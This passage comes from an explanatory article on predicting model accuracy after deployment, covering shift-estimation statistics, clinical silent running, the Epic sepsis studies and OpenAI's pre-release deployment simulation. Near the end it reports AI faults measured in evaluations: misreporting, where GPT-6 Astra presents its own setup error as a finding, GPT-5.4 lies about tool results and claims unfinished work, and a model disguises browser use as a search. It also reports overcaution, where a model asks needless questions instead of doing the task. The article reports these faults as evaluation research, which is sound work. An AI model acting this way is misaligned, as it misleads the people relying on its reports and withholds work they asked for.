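A single threshold also works poorly when one answer is much rarer than the others, as in most medical screening. Networks trained on such data tend to be overconfident about the common answer and underconfident about the rare one. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) calibrate each class separately and combine several confidence scores. They report estimation errors 43% lower for real-world classification and more than 50% lower for segmentation, the task of outlining structures in an image, over six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Their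 method also estimates sensitivity, the share of actual positive cases that the model finds, which is useful because a model can reach almost 100% accuracy on a rare disease by labelling everyone healthy. Li and colleagues mainly consider changes in how images are acquired, so their results are weaker evidence about sites where the relation between images and diagnoses has changed.

### Agreement between models

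Accuracy on the line left testers with a practical problem, because finding the line took labelled deployment data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way around this. Take several neural networks and record how often each pair gives the same answer, first on benchmark inputs and then on deployment inputs. This requires no labels. Across many networks and datasets, when the accuracies fell on a line, the agreement rates fell on a line with nearly the same slope $a$ and intercept $b$:

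$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_Q) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_P) + b, \qquad \Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_Q) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_P) + b$$

Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of benchmark inputs and 78% of deployment inputs, and another pair agrees on 70% and 51%. On a probit scale, the line through these points has a slope of about 1 and an intercept of about −0.5. If accuracy follows the same line, a model with 85% accuracy on the benchmark should have about 70% in deployment. When the accuracies didn't follow a line, the agreement rates generally didn't either, so a tester has some warning that the estimate may be unreliable. The paper doesn't claim that the pattern always holds.

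The slope and intercept are important. A simpler method omits them and estimates the error rate as the rate at which two training runs of the same model disagree. In Garg and colleagues' tests, this estimate was off by 17.9 points on Amazon reviews.

Estimating accuracy from agreement between models is harder with large pre-trained models, because two versions fine-tuned from one base model may share most of their mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared three ways of making the versions differ: shuffling the training data, training on different subsets, and starting the final layer from different random values. Only the random final layer reliably gave matching lines for accuracy and agreement. With the other two, the models agreed too much in deployment, which makes the accuracy estimate too high. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images,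 the average estimation error was 15% of the true accuracy with random final layers and 36 to 37% with the other two methods.

With suitably varied models, the method estimated performance on questions about Reddit posts to within 4%, compared with 19% for ATC. ATC was better on ImageNetV2 (3% compared with 8%). These comparisons left out shifts on which the agreement rates did not form a tight line, including the WILDS tissue slides. Leaving them out is fair when testing the method where it is meant to apply, but a tester whose data produce no such line gets no estimate. The method was also unreliable for models used without fine-tuning, which is how many organisations now use language models.

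Agreement can mislead because models may be wrong in the same way. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that agreement scores can even rise under shift while the predictions are consistently incorrect. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, try to reduce this risk by training a group of models to disagree with the deployed one:

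- The group first learns from the original training data, and every deployment input on which it mostly disagrees with the deployed model counts as a suspected mistake.
- Each suspected mistake gets a provisional label different from the deployed model's answer.
- A new group trains on these labels as well, which helps it find more mistakes, and the process repeats.

Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate if the group of models is right wherever the deployed model is right, and either is right or has members that disagree wherever the deployed model is wrong. On wildlife-camera images, one version of the method cut the estimation error by at least 70% compared with existing methods. Whether the conditions hold depends on the correct labels for the deployment data. They fail for the swapped "cat" and "dog" labels, because all models trained on the old labels agree and are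 wrong.

### Bounds from disagreement

When estimating risk, it matters whether a method tends to underestimate or overestimate accuracy. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, tested this on 11 image datasets. For models trained in ordinary ways, ATC's error estimates were off by 6.7 points on average, and only 30% were at least as high as the true error. When ATC overestimated accuracy, it did so by 8.4 points on average. The methods they compared usually overestimated accuracy by more when true accuracy was lower.

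Rosenfeld and Garg propose an upper bound instead. They train a second model, the critic $h$, to agree with the deployed model $f$ on benchmark inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment inputs. If $D_P$ and $D_Q$ are the measured rates of disagreement, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_Q(f) \le R_P(f) + D_Q(f,h) - D_P(f,h) + \sqrt{\frac{(n_P+4n_Q)\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_P\,n_Q}}$$

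where $R_P(f)$ is the error measured on the labelled benchmark sample. The last term allows for chance in samples of $n_P$ benchmark and $n_Q$ deployment cases. With 1,000 of each and $\delta$ at 1%, it adds 10.7 points, and with 10,000 of each it adds 3.4.

The critic's answers serve as a pessimistic guess at the correct ones. The bound assumes that the model's error rises no more under the true answers than it would if the critic's answers were correct. This assumption replaces the unknown $\lambda$ in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The new bound is also tighter because it covers only the model in use, while the older one covers every model training could have produced.

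In the example with sign "a", the worst critic predicts "negative" for every input. It disagrees with the model on 60% of benchmark inputs and 78% of deployment inputs, so the bound is $20\% + 18\% = 38\%$ before the allowance for chance. This bound covers both 14% and 22.25%, which no single estimate could do. It would not cover a site where "a" had come to mark negatives.

In the image tests, the bound held 99% of the time when the critic used the model's output scores, and it was 15 points from the true error on average. When the critic used the model's full internal features, the bound always held but was 28 points from the true error on average. For models trained with DANN and similar methods, the bound held only 75% of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg expected this drop because a simple critic can't separate old inputs from new ones in the features these methods learn.

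### Tests on language models

ATC requires a usable confidence score for each answer, and language models often lack one. Asking the model how sure it is may not produce one. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with internal signals in 30 models on 10 tasks, found only weak alignment, and advises against treating stated confidence as a calibrated probability.

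Stated scores are also coarse. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a model scoring 10,705 of its own answers used only eight distinct values and gave almost all the answers the same score. When nearly all cases are tied, a tester can't set a threshold that puts 12% of them below it. At a cut-off of 0.5, 91% of the wrong answers passed as correct.

Other models may predict a model's success better than the model itself does. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared a model's repeated judgements of whether it would answer correctly with the average judgement of many models. The many-model average predicted the model's success better in every case but one, where the two were nearly equal. This suggests that such judgements mostly reflect how hard a question is and contain little private information about the model's own abilities.

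Results are more mixed under distribution shift. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) derives confidence from agreement between answers. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, the method lowered calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.14 to 0.08. But when they came from different sets of mathematics problems, a variant that had done well on familiar data did worse than the model's raw probabilities.

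A company may only want to know which of several tasks a model is suited to. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested four models on 316 tasks, such as predicting an outcome from a person's survey answers. The best sign of success was how widely a model's predicted probabilities varied from case to case. A model that gives everyone nearly the same probability is probably getting no useful information from the data. On the 31 main tasks, this spread explained 60% of the variation in AUC for GPT-4o and 27% for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

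Testing the model on related questions helped much less. Only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUC was between datasets, and the rest was between tasks within the same dataset, so how well it predicted one survey answer was a poor guide to how well it predicted another. The smaller models' ratings of their own ability were uninformative, and GPT-4o's were somewhat informative. All four models are from 2024 or earlier, and self-ratings from current models may be better. Ren and colleagues recommend these signals for screening tasks, but still advise labelled tests before any consequential use.

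*Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?* (Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to predict which cases a classifier will get wrong, then ranks domains by the number of predicted errors. For offensive tweets from 15 American cities, the best predictor's ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the true ranking. For reviews in 15 product categories, the same predictor's correlation was about zero, and the highest from any other predictor was 0.39. True accuracy differed little between the product categories, which makes them hard to rank but also makes the ranking less important.

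### What a few labels add

Testers can use labels to answer some questions that they couldn't answer with any number of unlabelled inputs. In the example with sign "a", a tester could label 50 deployment inputs that show the sign. About 46 should be positive under label shift and 37 or 38 under covariate shift, so 50 labels would usually be enough to tell which shift occurred.

Active testing chooses which cases to label so that a few labels give a precise estimate. Suppose a model is unsure about 20% of deployment inputs and gets 40% of those wrong. It is confident about the other 80% and gets 1% of those wrong, so its true error is 8.8%. With 200 randomly chosen labels, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.9 points. With 100 labels from each group, the margin is ±2.5 points, about what 500 random labels would give.

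The tester must then weight each group by its real share of the inputs, because the plain average over those 200 labels would be 20.5%. Labeling only the cases where the model is unsure would also be a mistake. The estimate would depend on the untested assumption that the model is right whenever it is confident, and confident mistakes are common under shift.

Labels often have to serve other purposes too. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) uses one label budget for both changing a deployed model and judging whether the change helps, and every label requested for checking counts toward that budget.

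Prediction-powered inference combines a few human labels with a cheap automatic grader, such as a language model that marks another model's answers. The grader alone is risky. In the study of gated automation, a language-model judge accepted about 60% of wrong answers as correct. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the human labels to measure the grader's bias and then subtract it. For an error rate, let $g$ be 1 when the grader marks an answer wrong and $L$ be 1 when a human does. With $N$ answers that only the grader has marked and $n$ that both have marked, the estimate is

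$$\hat{R}_Q = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (g_j - L_j)$$

with a 95% margin of

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{g-L}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_g}{N}}$$

where each $\sigma^2$ is a variance.

Suppose the grader marks 12% of 10,000 deployment answers wrong. Humans also check a separate random sample of 400. In that sample the grader marks 52 answers wrong (13%) and the humans mark 68 (17%), because the grader missed 20 mistakes and wrongly faulted 4 good answers. The corrected estimate is

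$$12\% - (13\% - 17\%) = 16\%.$$

The margin is ±2.5 points, compared with ±3.7 for the 400 human labels alone. Reaching ±2.5 points with only human labels would take about 900.

The estimate is unbiased however poor the grader is, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows for language-model graders. But a poor grader widens the margin of error, which can end up wider than with human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a later refinement that adjusts how much the grader's marks count. It also notes that most work applying these methods to AI evaluation assumes that the choice of cases to label doesn't depend on earlier results. A tester who uses earlier results to choose each new case therefore needs one of the newer adaptive versions.

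In its basic form, the method also requires the human-checked answers to come from the same distribution as the rest. If the 400 came from the benchmark, the correction would remove the grader's bias on benchmark answers. But the grader might miss far more mistakes in deployment, and the narrow margin of error would not reflect this.

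## Testing at the place of use

An organisation with labelled cases from its own site can test a model on them in two main ways, without assuming any particular kind of shift. In local validation, testers run the finished model on the site's past cases, whose answers they know. In silent running, also called shadow mode, the model makes predictions on live cases, but nobody sees or acts on the predictions, and testers score them once the outcomes are known.

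### What each test can reveal

Let $R_{\text{records}}$ be the model's risk on the site's past records, $R_{\text{silent}}$ its risk on live cases while its output stays hidden, and $R_{\text{live}}$ its risk once staff use it. The risk gap is then a sum:

$$R_{\text{live}}-R_P=\underbrace{R_{\text{records}}-R_P}_{\text{local validation}}+\underbrace{R_{\text{silent}}-R_{\text{records}}}_{\text{silent running}}+\underbrace{R_{\text{live}}-R_{\text{silent}}}_{\text{only actual use}}$$

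Local validation captures any difference between the benchmark and the site's records, whether in the mix of patients, the equipment or the way doctors assign diagnoses. But records are tidier than live data. A past patient's record contains the blood test result, while a live model may have to make its prediction before the laboratory has sent it. Silent running exposes such problems. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* adds that silent running also tests whether delays or the number of alerts would make the system impractical.

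Neither test covers what happens when people respond to the output. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes, for example, that a silent run can't directly establish whether a system would reduce pathologists' workload.

*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that Great Ormond Street Hospital in London ran silently for the first six months of 2024. At each of 1,052 admissions to the heart services, the model predicted how long the child would stay. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them and later compared them with the actual stays. If clinicians had seen a prediction of four days, they might have planned for discharge on the fourth day and made the prediction come true.

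The labels in that test cost almost nothing, because every child eventually goes home and the hospital records the date. Labels cost far more when a specialist has to read each image. *AI as an intervention* calls prospective validation expensive, particularly in the form of randomised trials. In the United States, a silent study typically qualifies for a faster ethics review but needs a formal decision on whether the system is a medical device, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research‐Part 4*. Patients also miss the benefit of a good model during a silent study, since nobody acts on its correct warnings.

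Two silent runs may not be comparable. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that terminology and reporting vary widely and that healthcare has no formal guidance for such tests.

### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) independently tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%.

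Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but in Michigan it was 0.63. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* also cites the study's other main results, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays (18% of the total) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics in all but 183 of the 843 cases it caught.

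The alert burden depends on how one counts. *Transforming sepsis management* reports about 109 alerts per true case if staff re-examine a patient every time the score crosses the threshold, looking for sepsis within the next four hours. If they respond only to each patient's first alert and count sepsis at any later point in the stay, they examine about eight patients to find one case.

Epic replied that the study had used a hypothetical set-up and had left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. This is a fair objection to the 33% and the 12%, because a different alert threshold would have changed both. A different threshold would not have changed the AUC of 0.63, but refitting the model to local patients could have raised it.

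Different patients may explain only part of the difference between Epic's figure and Michigan's. In 2026, Wong and several new co-authors revisited the model and listed its use of antibiotics as a predictor and its non-clinical outcome labels among the likely causes. An antibiotic order usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection, so a model that relies on such orders can look accurate on past records but warn too late to be useful.

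Results also varied at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83 in external validations of the model's first version. The Michigan result was therefore no more reliable than Epic's own figure for predicting how the model would perform at another hospital.

### The second version at four health systems

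These figures describe the old version of the model. Epic released a second version in November 2022, and each hospital now trains it on its own past patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. For most comparisons, the study set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

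| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold that catches 60% | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, which this time fall within the range that outsiders measured. The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. It also remained useful when compared with the doctors, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 even when a case counted as recognised from the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

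The sites still differ considerably, and which one looks best depends on the measure. MetroHealth has the highest AUC, but a larger share of the patients flagged in Oregon had sepsis, because sepsis is more than three times as common there. A threshold chosen at one site may also not work at another. A hospital whose scores were distributed like Michigan's would miss its 60% target if it used Emory's threshold of 37.

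The last row of the table is easy to overlook. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria for sepsis within that time. The 60% applies only to the remaining cases. Of all Michigan's sepsis cases in the study, the model therefore caught

$$(1-0.301)\times 60\% \approx 42\%$$

in time, compared with 54% at Emory. The missing 30% reflects how quickly staff draw blood and how quickly the laboratory reports the result. A better model couldn't fix it without learning to manage without the blood count.

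Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier for the model to predict when patients arrive with it than when it starts on the ward. About 72% of Emory's cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan. The two sites with only large referral hospitals also had the lower AUCs, and their patients tended to have longer and more complicated stays. Four sites are too few to separate these explanations.

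Alerts are still a burden on staff, who would have to respond to 21 to 35 of them to find one patient who develops sepsis within the next 12 hours. The figure at Michigan was 69 for sepsis within the next four hours. That looks better than the 109 reported in 2021, particularly since the threshold now catches a larger share of cases, but the two studies defined sepsis differently.

The study tested the new version live, so its alerts could affect the results. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert might prompt those orders, which would make the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The old version ran silently during the study and couldn't have this effect, so the comparison may favor the new one. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the measured accuracy may be too high, but give two reasons to think the effect was limited.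 The share of patients who met the definition didn't rise after the switch, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old version. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

The definition also excludes patients with untreated sepsis. They count as healthy, so the model's score doesn't rise when it flags them or fall when it misses them, although a warning would matter most in these cases.

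### Retinal photographs in Thai clinics

The Thai field study mentioned at the start concerned Google's model for diabetic eye disease, which Google had already tested on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 retinal images from the national screening programme, so the country, disease and programme all matched the place of use. The images differed from clinic images in one respect, because all of them were gradable (clear enough to diagnose).

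Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses in eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 images through the system, and it rejected 21% of them as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that they couldn't darken properly. Slow internet connections sometimes delayed uploads and held up the queue of patients. Patients whose images the system rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, and some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because they might have to make that journey.

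Refusing to grade a bad photograph is sensible behaviour, and a test that scores only the graded images counts it as no error at all. Whether it is one depends on the loss. Suppose the model misdiagnoses 5% of the images it accepts (an invented figure), and suppose a wasted journey counts as a failure too. The failure rate is then

$$0.79\times 5\% + 21\% \approx 25\%,$$

and most of it comes from images that a test on gradable photographs would have left out. This is the fog problem again, except that here the testers' own selection rule removed the fog.

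A silent run in the same clinics would have revealed the rejected images and slow uploads, since both happen whether or not anyone sees a diagnosis. But it wouldn't have shown nurses steering patients away.

The system's diagnoses seem to have remained accurate in use. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the Thai programme screened between December 2018 and March 2020. A retina specialist checked every image as a precaution. The system was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The problems in the clinics were mainly with obtaining usable images and with what happened to patients afterwards.

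This study and the first Epic study are too old to show how well current models read images or records. Their lesson about test data is still relevant, because many products have been tested less than the one in this study. For the eye-screening products OphtAI and MONA DR, for example, *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found no published evidence stronger than a retrospective test.

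### Testing on an organisation's own work

The same approach works for general-purpose models, though office work has no equivalent of a sepsis diagnosis to score against. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored models against its own staff's standards. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the design of the first round, held in October 2026. Six models each attempted 11 tasks from Epoch's work in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research project design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would have. It got one attempt per task and no human help.

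Epoch staff graded the results by hand against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. The score is the share of requirements met, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that a manager would still reject work at this level or send it back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

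In a second round in November, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In October, Mantell and Stewart had put GPT-6 Astra three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on that index, but the two were level on Epoch's tasks, so the index would have been little help in choosing between them for that kind of work.

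It is less clear how well these results apply outside Epoch. The October models did best on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worst on tasks that required judgement, so a company that mostly needs code might get better results. It could reweight the scores to match its own mix of tasks, as with day and night images, but only for types of work that Epoch also does.

Sampling error matters here too. Suppose one model beats another by an average of 15 points over 11 tasks. If the gap varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% margin of error on the average is about ±13 points, which is smaller than the lead. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin is about ±20, and the lead could plausibly be due to chance.

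The choice of tasks also affects how to interpret the finding that no model met the standard. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping tasks once models can do them keeps the test informative about the remaining tasks, but it also means the scores understate how much of Epoch's work AI can already do.

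### Small samples and the next site

A common objection to local tests is that they are too small to trust. Suppose a site labels 100 randomly chosen cases and finds 10 errors. With $\hat p = 0.1$, $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula, a standard choice for small samples, gives the 95% interval

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} = 5.5\%\ \text{to}\ 17.4\%.$$

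That is wide, with the upper end more than three times the lower. Halving the width would take about 400 cases.

A small local test can estimate a site's error rate more accurately than a large benchmark, even though its margin of error is wider. For the camera, 50,000 benchmark images would estimate the 3.8% benchmark error to within 0.2 points. But the true error at the darker site was 11%, so the benchmark figure was off by 7.2 points, more than the local test's margin of roughly 6 points. The local interval also excludes 3.8%. If the site's true error rate were 3.8%, 10 or more errors in 100 cases would occur less than one time in a hundred.

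The objection holds when the risk gap is small. If the true error rate is 10%, an estimate from 100 cases is typically off by about 3 points, so a benchmark figure that is off by only 1 point would be the better guess. But nobody knows that the gap is that small before testing locally.

Testing a model for a rare condition requires enough positive cases to estimate the share it misses. A hundred random patients at MetroHealth would include about two with sepsis, which is too few. Large hospitals can collect enough cases by waiting. At the rates in the 2026 study, each of the four health systems would see 100 sepsis cases within about three weeks. A small hospital with one case a week would need two years, and by then its patients or software may have changed.

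Results from the four large hospitals can't give such a hospital a precise estimate of its own AUC. The study measures the AUC at each site to within about 0.01, but the sites range from 0.82 to 0.92. If we treat them as a random sample of hospitals whose AUCs follow a normal distribution, the 95% range for a fifth hospital runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1. More patients from the same four sites would hardly narrow this range. With 100 sepsis cases of its own and a few thousand other patients, the fifth hospital could estimate its AUC to within about 0.05.

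## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased language model

A silent run needs live cases, and a chatbot has none until people can use it, but its developer does have people's conversations with the previous model. OpenAI samples these conversations, has the new model write the next reply in each, and counts the faults. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced the method in June 2026 as Deployment Simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested it on GPT-5 series releases in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

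Most pre-release safety tests use prompts written for the test, or real prompts on which an earlier model failed. These prompts show how a model handles hard cases. But the failure rate on them has no fixed relation to the rate in ordinary use, because testers chose them for their difficulty. A random sample of real conversations avoids this selection bias.

### From old conversations to a forecast

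The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a set-up as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each known kind of fault, and measure the share of replies that contain it. That share is the forecast.
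5. After release, apply the same procedure to the new model's real conversations and compare.

A fault has rate $r(X \to Y)$ when model $X$ answers conversations taken from model $Y$, and rate $r(X)$ when people use $X$. The forecast uses $r(X \to Y)$ to estimate $r(X)$. This method is meant to keep the data gap small by drawing test inputs from the closest available stand-in for $Q$, whereas importance weighting corrects for the gap after the test.

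The third step is harder before release than after. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models look for conversations in which the user's mood worsened, and then judge whether ChatGPT had caused this. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, the user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, ran it, and complained that it had deleted all of their data. A replayed conversation stops at the new model's reply, so it doesn't include the user's reaction to that reply.

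### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all with "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.4 they forecast 20 kinds of fault. Eleven involve disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing a tool's results and claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. GPT-5 graded the replies.

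The forecasts' value as evidence depends partly on when they were made. Williams and colleagues registered a first set for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a revised set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the revised set. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

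The error of a forecast is the larger of the two rates divided by the smaller, so forecasting either 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10 is a 1.5-fold error. OpenAI gives 1.5-fold as the median across all the forecasts. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in faults per 100,000 replies:

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
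| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, the worst error for that model. Assuming that the old rate would continue would have given an estimate only about 3 times too low.

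A developer deciding whether to release a model may only need to know whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Both methods cover nine kinds of disallowed content, giving 27 comparisons over three releases. The real rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 of them. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

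That is a good record, with some qualifications. Nine of the 13 cases are retrospective. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses concern extremist content, where none of the models failed on any prompt, so the method predicted no change. Without those three, the simulation was right in 9 of the 10 remaining cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, both close to chance.

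Before release, a developer doesn't know which rates will actually change 1.5-fold, and so can't identify the cases where the method does well, but does know the size of the forecast change. By the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 comparisons, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of those 12. This number seems more useful, and it is still fairly encouraging.

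Forecasting the actual rate is harder. The simulation was closer than the previous model's rate for 11 of the 20 faults, but it did no better on average. The registered test scored each forecast rate $p$ against the observed rate $\theta$ by

$$-\theta \ln p - (1-\theta)\ln(1-p),$$

where lower is better. This score gives most weight to common faults. The excellent forecast for lying about tools improved the total by 0.00097, and the poor one for invented facts worsened it by 0.0010, so the two roughly cancelled out. Calculator hacking then added another 0.00057 to the wrong side. By comparison, a better forecast for extremist content, which is rare, improved the total by only 0.00001.

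The old rate predicts well when successive models behave alike. The simulation had a smaller error than the old rate for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. It also did better than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts for 6 of 9 faults, with a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues don't count this as a confirmed result, because they had to correct a mistake in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones made before release, gave a p-value of 0.13 on the same test.

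Calculator hacking is the only significant new misalignment that Williams and colleagues know of in ChatGPT traffic over this period, so it is the only real test of their automated search for unknown faults. The search, run afterwards on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, would have found it. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the search would find subtler faults.

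### Conversation error and environment error

A forecast can miss because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the test set-up makes the model behave differently from the product. After release, Williams and colleagues could separate the two by having GPT-5.4 also answer a sample of its own real conversations in the simulator:

$$\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.2)}{r(5.4\to 5.4)}}_{\text{conversation error}}\times\underbrace{\frac{r(5.4\to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment error}}$$

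In the first fraction on the right, the model and the simulator are the same and only the source of the conversations differs. In the second, the conversations come from the same model and only the surroundings differ. The two errors can partly cancel if one is upward and the other downward.

The data gap causes conversation error, but environment error would remain even if $P$ and $Q$ contained exactly the same conversations. Environment error also accounted for most of the largest misses. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold, so the environment error for calculator hacking must have been at least 8-fold.

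Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the errors was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT. They have since fixed this. A fault such as misusing a browser tool could easily change with the software around the model. If they are right, better engineering should remove many of the worst errors. The small conversation error offers only limited reassurance, because these releases came within months of each other and served much the same users. Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence about a model that can do something quite new.

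They also found that fault rates change while a single model is in use. The rate of the typical fault varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may have caused some of the weekly variation. They sampled from a long stretch of past traffic and now think that the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

A developer can measure environment error before a release by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, does this for GPT-5.5. The median error was 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour. The errors for disallowed content were mostly consistent with chance, but several of those for other misbehaviour were too large for chance to explain.

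For the same reason, OpenAI now compares two simulations instead of comparing a simulation with real use. If the simulator halves the rate of a fault for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. For GPT-5.4 this would have helped with harassment. The simulator gave rates of 37.6 for the old model and 36.5 for the new one, and the old model's real rate was 56.0, so the adjusted forecast is

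$$56.0\times\frac{36.5}{37.6}\approx 54,$$

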